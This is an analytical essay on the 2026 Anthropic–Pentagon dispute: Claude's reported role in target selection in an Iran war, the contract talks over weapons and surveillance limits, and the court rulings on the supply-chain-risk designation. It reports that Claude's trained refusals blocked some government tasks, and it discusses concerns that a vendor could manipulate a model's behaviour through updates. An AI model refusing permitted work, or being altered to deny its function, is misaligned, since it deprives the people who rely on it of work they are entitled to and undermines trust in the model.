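A safety rule can reasonably lapse once the reason for it has gone. Regulators keep a new drug off the market only until trials show that it works and is reasonably safe. But in a drug trial the company must meet a set standard, and a regulator judges the result. Amodei's statement doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, a test or who would judge the result. In an interview on February 28, published by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress needed to set formal rules. If Congress doesn't, Anthropic will decide when its own product is ready, probably while a customer is eager to have it. Anthropic revised its scaling policy that same month, which is a good reason to want the standard in writing beforehand.

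### Claude in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military still had Claude because the order gave the department six months to phase it out. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) notes that two unnamed sources confirmed Claude's use and that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model.

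Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, later reported for Bloomberg that Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, with Claude and other AI tools, to help generate "points of interest" and speed up its operations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), the system also ranks targets by strategic importance and helps match weapons to them. Central Command said it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6.

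There is reasonably good evidence that Claude was part of the software that supported target selection in the war. The reports do not show how many of the 13,000 targets it suggested, or how often officers rejected its suggestions. According to the university's notice, Claude helped strike the first 1,000, but that figure counts everything the military hit in the first 24 hours, whether or not Claude helped choose it, and Maven also used other AI tools.

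Anthropic's limits allowed this as long as people approved the attacks, which made it the second case in the table. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether he was comfortable with Claude helping the military hit more targets and kill people more quickly. He said he supported making the United States more effective militarily, because strength deters wars. He thought policy had to stay with military decision-makers.

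Futrelle and others had warned that human approval could become a formality, and The Next Web argues that Central Command's own figures support the concern.

The figures support this claim only weakly. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 90 seconds, but many officers can review targets at once, and planners may have chosen a large share of the targets before the war began. The figures don't include how long each officer spent on a target or what information the officer had besides the software's recommendation, and both are needed to judge whether the review was careful.

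Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once directed Project Maven, described a more convincing mechanism. He told a workshop at Stanford that AI could give officers more time to think about each decision, but that "Type A" personalities in the military may use that time to make more decisions instead. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked, according to Manson and Chang.

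### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that the attack killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Next Web reported that Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations had investigated and concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. By June, the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility and was still investigating.

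Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* relays a *New York Times* report that preliminary inquiries had found the United States at fault. Outdated targeting data may have been the cause, since the school stood on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings. People soon speculated that Claude had mistaken the school for a military site. On the radio program Science Friday, the journalist Karen Hao said this was unclear and noted that US officials had told the *Times* that AI was probably not to blame. Those officials were hardly neutral, but none of this reporting establishes that Claude played any part in the strike.

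When Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike in June, he called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He still maintained that the use had not violated the company's policies. He said Anthropic's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it.

The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the principle had been obeyed without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is valid but limited. Amodei could reasonably infer that a person had approved the strike, because that is how the military says it works, but he was assuming this about a customer he could not observe. He had stronger grounds for what he said about the limits themselves. If Claude had suggested the school as a target and an officer had approved it, Anthropic's terms would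 have permitted that use.

That result is uncomfortable for a company concerned with unreliable AI. The weapons limit governs who makes the final decision, but not how good that decision is. If old data did cause the strike, a person, with or without help from AI, presumably approved it without noticing the mistake. Amodei thought Minab showed why a human must decide, but it could just as easily show how little protection human approval sometimes provides.

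### Whether Anthropic could detect a breach

Because Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, it would have to learn of any breach from someone else.

Anthropic could ask how the department used Claude, but asking turned out to be risky, and a supplier in that position would learn to ask fewer questions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a military software vendor that the department took as questioning Claude's use in an operation. Michael later gave this as one of his reasons for treating the company as a security threat, even though Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

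A breach of the weapons limit might eventually become public through the annual reports to Congress or through witnesses to an attack. But investigators can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether anyone approved its target. The Minab strike was one of the most closely investigated of the war, and more than three months later Anthropic's chief executive still did not know whether his product had played a role.

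Mass surveillance would be harder still to detect, because the people in a database of profiles have no reason to know it exists. In a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) warned that government secrecy keeps even lawmakers from learning when generative AI makes mistakes. The same secrecy would hide deliberate violations at least as well.

But secrecy did not make checks impossible. The department had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the company could support classified projects. In principle, a contract could have let cleared staff inspect a sample of the records, or required the department to report certain uses. Hegseth would probably have called this a veto, since he objected even to limits that Anthropic could not enforce. Still, if Anthropic had insisted on inspections, it would have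 had some basis for saying in June that the military had obeyed its principle.

The limits had some value even without inspections. Most officials try to follow the contracts they work under, and a written prohibition gives a government lawyer grounds to refuse an improper request and a whistleblower a specific violation to report. But the limits gave Anthropic no independent way to know whether its customer had complied.

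### How much two narrow limits can carry

Shanahan called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he was more sympathetic to the company than he had been to Google in 2018, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). His support is useful to Anthropic because he had run Project Maven when Google's employees rebelled against it, and might have been expected to side with the Pentagon. By June, however, he was warning that putting Claude into Maven could weaken human judgment. The two views are compatible, because Anthropic's limits can be reasonable without addressing this more immediate danger.

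Anthropic can fairly answer that it never meant two contract terms to represent all of its safety work, which also includes research and model testing. The terms also cover extreme uses, where a mistake or an abuse of power could be very hard to reverse. The surveillance limit is the more substantial of the two in practice because it forbids something that the law largely permits, that agencies already have the data to attempt, and that contractors for federal law enforcement reportedly asked for in 2025.

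Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit also applies to a use the limit allowed. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, it is also unreliable when it ranks targets for an officer. Anthropic depends on the officer to catch Claude's mistakes, which is sensible if the officer has enough time and another source of information, but the limit required neither. Anthropic permitted this use knowing that it would not see the results, so it could not learn how often Claude was wrong about a target or how often anyone noticed.

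One might have expected a company with Anthropic's founding concerns to care about that error rate at least as much as about weapons the department was not known to be building with Claude. It could have asked for a minimum standard of human review, or notice when a strike Claude had helped plan killed civilians. These terms would have been less dramatic than a ban on autonomous weapons, but they would have applied to the war the military was already fighting.

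## How the negotiations of January to March 2026 broke down

Amodei and Emil Michael argued over the two limits by email from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. The emails became public at the end of June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits, according to The Next Web. Readers can now compare the positions Amodei held to in private with what he said in public, which helps distinguish principle from concern for reputation.

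### The missile question

The first quarrel was over a hypothetical question put to Amodei in early December: what if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them? His answer outraged Michael, Albergotti reported. By late February the two sides were giving very different accounts of the conversation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

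Michael described it differently on X and under oath. On X, he wrote that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans. He told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He took this to mean that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

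If the sworn account is accurate, Anthropic hurt its case by offering to waive its ban in an emergency. A flat ban would not require anyone to call the company, but an officer would have to ask for a waiver, perhaps with missiles in the air. Anthropic also proposed contract language expressly disclaiming any authority over operations, according to the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the phone call was the real problem, that language should have largely settled the dispute.

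### The January directive

Hegseth made the demand department policy on January 9. His new AI strategy gave Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported. Anthropic was therefore negotiating with the official responsible for removing its limits. The 180 days ran until July 8, so the directive alone doesn't explain why the department later gave Anthropic only until the end of February.

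Hegseth placed the instruction under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". In the same section he attacked diversity programs and told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning". The contract rule and the complaint about left-wing software remained mixed for the rest of the dispute.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department was pressing four AI companies, not only Anthropic, to allow their tools to be used for all lawful purposes, including weapons development and battlefield operations. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but that their tools were not yet running on its classified networks. The demand mattered most for Anthropic because the military already relied on Claude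 for its most sensitive work.

The emails became tense that month. After weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". Amodei repeated the two limits and, on January 15, sent a detailed explanation of his proposed safeguards. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He asked the company to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

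Reporters soon had the story. In January, Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei published his essay on the dangers of powerful AI, which set out red lines for democracies. Both negotiators complained by email about the "noise", and Amodei objected to remarks by "senior administration officials". The period in which Anthropic held its position out of public view was therefore short, covering the fall talks, December and perhaps the first weeks of January.

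### What Anthropic asked about Venezuela

The United States captured Nicolás Maduro in January, reportedly with help from Claude. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* that Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about this use of its model and that its $200 million contract was now in doubt. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

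In his sworn version, given in March, Michael complained about a comment an unnamed executive had made to a military software vendor. The August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not identify the operation the executive asked about, but it was presumably the one in Venezuela.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an executive can ask a business partner an awkward question without the company objecting to anything. It matters a great deal whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the job was right, but the court found nothing in the government's record that answered this. Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the operation.

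The department had some reason to be uneasy, since it had just learned how much it depended on Anthropic. But neither of the company's two limits covered the raid, as long as people chose the targets. If the raid itself troubled the executive, someone senior at Anthropic had moral doubts that went beyond those limits, and Amodei chose not to press them. This makes it hard to believe that he was trying to gain a say over operations. It also means that critics such as Spencer Ackerman have a fair point about how much he was willing to accept.

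### The ultimatum

On February 15, Axios reported that the department was considering cutting ties with Anthropic. Amodei emailed Michael at 10:27 that night. *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email, in which Amodei thanked Michael for his message and offered some clarifications because Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Amodei evidently still thought better drafting might produce a deal.

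Amodei met Hegseth on Tuesday, February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and later described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that his many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or that anyone had tampered with it.

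He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. This is a good debating point but not quite right, because a customer can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, and the department later described its position in roughly those terms. But the designation is meant to address the risk of sabotage, and if Hegseth had feared that, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the model would have been a strange response.

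On Thursday Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, publicly repeated the ultimatum, with the deadline now at 5:01 p.m. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he mentioned the designation and the loss of the contract but not the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused the same day, and Michael responded with his "God-complex" attack. Yet Heck swore that the private negotiations remained "cordial and amicable" through Friday, and Michael did not dispute this in his sworn statements.

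### February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 74 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave departments already using it six months to stop, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. He too wanted Anthropic to keep working for up to six months, until the department could move to "a better and more patriotic service". The bombing of Iran began the next day, which may explain some of the hurry. It also makes the designation look odder, since the department was about to go to war using a product that its secretary had just called a security risk.

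Civilian agencies acted quickly. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" on the president's orders. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

Anthropic replied on Friday that it had heard nothing directly from the department or the White House about the state of the talks. It promised to go to court and said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits. It added that, as far as it knew, the limits had not affected any government mission. This was a reasonable complaint about the severity of the punishment, but it also means that Anthropic had given up little by holding the limits before that week.

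### The clause that was left

By then the disagreement had become small. Anthropic told the court that the two sides had nearly agreed on wording about autonomous weapons. The remaining disagreement was mostly about surveillance, particularly whether the department could use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans.

The department wanted to delete the clause on bulk data. According to The Decoder, Amodei told his staff in a memo that Friday that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's other terms if Anthropic dropped the clause. He refused. Without it, the contract might still have banned mass surveillance, but the department could have argued that analyzing purchased records was not surveillance.

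The bargaining continued after the deadline. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". He had agreed to remove "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection, which he said essentially restored Anthropic's wording from the night before. He required only one other change, replacing "only as permitted under", presumably referring to the law, with "in accordance with".

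Both edits mattered. Michael made a real concession by dropping the word "unlawful", because a ban on unlawful bulk collection adds nothing to the law. In the other edit, "only as permitted under" suggests that some law has to authorize the activity, whereas "in accordance with" may require only that no law forbids it. If Congress has never addressed a practice, the first phrase could rule it out and the second could allow it. A court might not have read the phrases so strictly, but two sides that had argued for months about gaps in the law would have had reason to care about the difference.

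Michael's email is also hard to reconcile with the department's public position. Parnell had said that no company would dictate terms, and Hegseth had said that his decision was final. Despite their public statements, both sides were still bargaining over contract language, and Michael was accepting some of Anthropic's wording.

### Designation while negotiating

On March 2, Michael completed a four-page memorandum recommending action against Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on March 4, the same day Michael sent Amodei a friendly email saying they were close to a deal.

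Michael later told the court that the continuing talks did not undermine the designation, because the department would consider any information that might justify changing it. That is possible in principle, since a government can punish a company and still be willing to hear from it. But if the department had feared sabotage, a small change to the wording of a surveillance clause would not have made Anthropic trustworthy. The designation makes more sense as leverage or punishment than as a response to an honest fear about Claude.

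On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations with Michael. Amodei described their conversations over the past several days as productive, but the two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

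### The leaked memo

The talks had suffered another setback on March 4, when The Information published a memo Amodei had written the previous Friday, within hours of the two bans and OpenAI's announcement of its own Pentagon deal. The memo was much angrier than anything in his emails to Michael.

Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or flattered him. He contrasted this with OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, reportedly gave $25 million with his wife to a political committee supporting Trump. He said Anthropic had supported AI regulation, told the truth about job losses and "actually held our red lines with integrity". He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. According to Fortune (2026), he also called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters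 "Twitter morons".

In his apology the next day, he also called the memo an out-of-date assessment and denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He did not say that any particular claim in it was false.

The memo is useful but imperfect evidence of what Amodei believed. He wrote it in anger and without expecting to publish it, and he described the limits as he had in his emails and public statements. But he was writing to employees who had just watched the president attack their company, and a chief executive in that position would be unlikely to admit that he had been bluffing.

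Amodei's apology to the Pentagon, made within a day, counts against Jack Poulson's suggestion that the feud was a marketing strategy aimed at liberals. Amodei would have had no need to apologize if he had wanted to be known for standing up to Trump, and he seems to have wanted the Pentagon back as a customer.

Hegseth signed the designation the day before the memo became public, so the memo did not cause it. But the memo may have helped to end the talks. Michael sent his "very close" email shortly before the memo appeared, and reading that his department tells "straight up lies" may have made him less willing to compromise.

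### Whether the quarrel was political

Amodei's explanation in the memo was partly political, and there was plenty of history to support it. Before the 2024 election, he urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris and described Trump as a "feudal warlord". In 2025, Anthropic lobbied against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. It also hired several people from the Biden administration:

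- Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the government's AI Safety Institute;
- Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council;
- Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, saw these hires as evidence that Anthropic would not support the president's agenda. He also held it against Amodei that he had gone to the World Economic Forum instead of Trump's inauguration. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping an industry's rules to suit one company, and Sacks presumably meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into adopting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Amodei published a rebuttal that month, and in December he met administration officials and senators to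 try to repair relations.

The Pentagon dispute does not fit well with Sacks's charge, which, if true, would make Anthropic's safety talk a business strategy. A company that wants the government to write favorable rules would normally avoid a public fight with the people writing them, though it might hope for a friendlier administration later.

Politics helps explain how the government punished Anthropic. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth blamed "Silicon Valley ideology" and effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and has close ties to AI safety. According to OPB, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, said "Anthropic hates Western Civilization" after Michael drew attention to an old line in Claude's guiding principles about considering non-Western perspectives. The president's ban also extended far beyond the military.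 Judge Lin observed in her March order that it would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

Michael also had a possible conflict of interest. The Next Web cites reports by The Guardian and ProPublica that financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, which stood to gain if the department dropped Anthropic. There is no evidence that this affected his conduct, and his willingness to sign a deal on March 4 suggests it didn't.

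Politics is a much weaker explanation of the original demand. Amodei had supported Harris, and Kelly had joined Anthropic, before the department gave the company its agreement in July 2025. Officials could have excluded a political enemy then, but they bought its product, cleared it for classified work, and asked the company for the same contract term they wanted from everyone else. Anthropic's politics probably made officials quicker to see its refusal as disloyalty, and made Trump more willing to respond with a ban on the whole company.

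The role of personal hostility is harder to judge. Hornstein, a reporter at The Information, saw the clash as a fight over both principles and personal grudges. That seems right for late February and early March, when Michael was insulting Amodei in public and Amodei was writing his memo. The January emails read more like an ordinary contract dispute between two people who disagreed about who should trust whom.

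### How much sincerity the sequence supports

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, discussed exceptions to the two that remained and was still exchanging wording after Hegseth had declared his decision final. But a company can bargain over the wording of a limit without being willing to give it up. Amodei described the same two limits in private and in public, and he refused on February 26 knowing what Hegseth had threatened to do.

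The dispute over bulk data is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than Amodei's speeches are. If the company had cared only about appearances, it could have accepted a contract that prohibited "unlawful" mass surveillance, announced that both limits had survived and kept its customer. Few people would have studied the clause, and parts of the contract might never have become public. Instead, Anthropic risked the relationship over a phrase about analyzing purchased records, where the law left the most room for the surveillance Amodei feared.

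A cynic could answer that the contract would have leaked and Anthropic's staff would have understood what it lacked. The public criticism of OpenAI's surveillance terms a few days later shows that this was a real danger. But Amodei had to decide before that criticism, when he already faced the threat of a blacklist. The account of the final offer also comes largely from him, although Michael's March 4 email confirms that the bulk collection clause was still in dispute.

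It is unclear whether Amodei would have accepted "in accordance with". If he had, the limit might have allowed anything Congress had failed to prohibit, and Anthropic's position would have differed from the department's mostly in presentation. If he had refused, the case that Anthropic acted on principle would be even stronger.

Amodei was sincere about the two limits, but he was also willing to do military work. In the statement promising to sue, Anthropic also wrote that it had "every intention of continuing" to support American troops, as it had since June 2024. The next week, with Claude already in use in the Iran war, Anthropic offered to provide it at nominal cost. During these three months, Amodei never threatened to withdraw Claude over what the military was doing with it, in Venezuela, Iran or anywhere else. He wanted very much to stay, and offered to leave only if the department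 could not accept the two limits.

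## What the courts decided about motive, risk and authority

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit may review a decision under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and a company has 60 days after receiving notice to petition that court (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Everything else went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco: the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all federal agencies, and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must stop doing business with Anthropic.

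The two laws define a supply chain risk in slightly different words. Section 3252 arose because Congress worried in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Much of the litigation depended on this difference in wording, because Anthropic is hard to describe as an adversary but is certainly a person in the legal sense.

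Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049 (Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao) |
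| What the designation barred | Supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Supplying the department, directly or as a subcontractor; contractors could still use Claude for other customers |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked, along with the two wider bans | April 8: left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: upheld, 2–1 |
| Status in November 2026 | Set aside; the government's appeal from the March order was on hold when Lin ruled in August | In force; petition for rehearing pending |

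### The retaliation ruling in San Francisco

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that barred the government from enforcing any of the three measures before her while the case continued. The injunction did not make the department use Claude, and it left officials free to do anything they could lawfully have done before the measures began. The government appealed on April 2 but never sought an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

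Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled in August without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the second point. On the first, it argued that a company bargaining over a contract isn't engaged in speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing in public about how the government should use frontier AI, and contract talks can raise questions of great public concern.

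Most of the evidence about motive came from the officials themselves:

- Hegseth's post announcing the ban attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling".
- Michael's four-page memorandum, the government's only written analysis of the risk, complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
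- The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers.
- Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the department had begun the formal process of justifying it. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

She also looked at what the government did afterward. In April, Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaboration. News outlets reported that NASA and the department's own National Security Agency had started using Mythos. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want this help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

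Once Anthropic had made its case, the government had to show that it would have taken the same measures if the company had kept quiet. The government's best argument was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and faced measures only when it refused a contract term. Lin replied that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department had praised Claude and given Anthropic a security clearance. She also read one government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing, since the department said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms.

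That last inference seems too strong. A department can worry about a supplier that has signed its terms and still not blacklist it, and on February 24 Hegseth had offered Anthropic the chance to avoid blacklisting by agreeing to his terms. He didn't ask the company to stay silent, and he made the threat two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin answered that press coverage had started weeks earlier, which is true but doesn't change what Hegseth demanded.

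The breadth of the punishment is better evidence for Lin's conclusion. A refused contract term can explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why a housing finance regulator announced it was dropping Anthropic's products too, or why a defense contractor should have to stop using Claude in its work for civilian customers. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no, though Lin considered the question long settled.

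### What Lin held about risk and procedure

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The main risk raised in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed sworn statements that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government produced nothing to contradict them. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

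The department also did not follow its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before it designates a supplier. The record instead contained the memorandum by Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei. Neither the memorandum nor Hegseth's letters to Congress described any less intrusive measure that the department had considered. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and Lin held that they were not harmless.

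Her due process ruling followed from this. Unless the matter is urgent, the government must hear from a company before labeling it a danger and taking away its right to compete for contracts. Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier that month about Hesai, which the Department of Defense had listed as a "Chinese military company". She thought an earlier hearing would have been useful in Anthropic's case because the company could quickly have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

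Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps. On the rest, she held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, an order setting them aside and an injunction against enforcing them.

Thayer, who had filed the brief supporting the government in Washington, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end a court's inquiry just by invoking national security. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps some control over lawful uses of its product. Her ruling had left the department free to avoid that uncertainty by choosing another supplier.

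### The refusal to suspend the second designation

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went ahead. The three judges refused on April 8 without deciding who was likely to win. They wrote in their order, listed on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found no precedent that helped much.

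The judges decided whether to suspend the designation by comparing harms. Anthropic would probably suffer some financial loss it could never recover, but a suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted in the middle of a war. The judges also cited Amodei's leaked memo as a sign of how badly relations had broken down. However, they thought Anthropic's challenges were substantial and agreed to hear the case quickly.

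The judges who issued this order were deciding whether to intervene during a war, not whether Hegseth had acted lawfully. The order's significance is therefore easy to overstate, although it came less than two weeks after Lin's injunction and seemed to contradict it. In its most revealing passage, the judges asked the lawyers whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. It turned out that Anthropic could do so only before delivery, and it lost largely because of that ability.

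The judges' remarks at argument on May 19 suggested how they might rule. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

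### The majority on risk

Katsas wrote the September decision, and Rao joined it. Their reasoning starts from the breadth of section 4713, under which a supply chain risk exists if any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. They held that the law does not require a bad motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quoted the opinion.

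The opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse collection describes two ways Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic has disabled some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which Jared Kaplan described to the court as a set of principles, such as respecting privacy and political freedom and balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. In Amodei's words, the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

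Katsas wrote that these restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. The best documented case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

The majority was right that this can happen, and Anthropic did not deny that it trains Claude to decline some requests. But the case is a weak basis for predicting trouble in a war, because the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Lin also found no evidence that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. She noted that Anthropic had heard only praise for Claude's performance from its government customers, apart from the talks over the two limits.

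The department could also look for such refusals when it tests each new version with prompts that imitate real work. These tests would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military requests, but they might miss a refusal that appeared only in a rare situation, and many rare situations can arise in battle.

Anthropic's main defense was that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority accepted that Anthropic can't access an installed model but thought this missed the point, because the department will need new versions. Katsas wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude will do.

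The court also found reason for concern in an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation overseas. It described this as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. A customer may stay nervous even after a reassurance like Amodei's, although the question could not have changed the model already installed.

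As for less intrusive measures, the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The wording of the two laws is the strongest support for this reading. Congress already had a narrower definition in section 3252 when it wrote a broader one eight years later, so the majority could say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute even though it ruled the other way. The courts do not contradict each other on what the two laws mean.

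The majority's reading is weak because it covers so many suppliers. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and so manipulates its product in the majority's sense. The definition therefore can't explain why Hegseth excluded Anthropic and not the others. The majority could answer that the secretary must also find an exclusion necessary, and that he has less reason to do so when a supplier accepts all lawful uses. But accepting those terms wouldn't change which requests the supplier's model refuses.

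The department objected to the two limits Anthropic was fighting for, which were promises in a contract. But it won because the court upheld a different risk, which came from the model's trained refusals.

### The majority on speech and notice

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but disagreed with her about why the department had excluded the company. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for wanting more regulation of AI.

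The courts differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went far beyond anything the refusal could explain. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is roughly what one would expect from a customer that can't get the terms it wants. The majority's explanation is plausible for that narrower measure.

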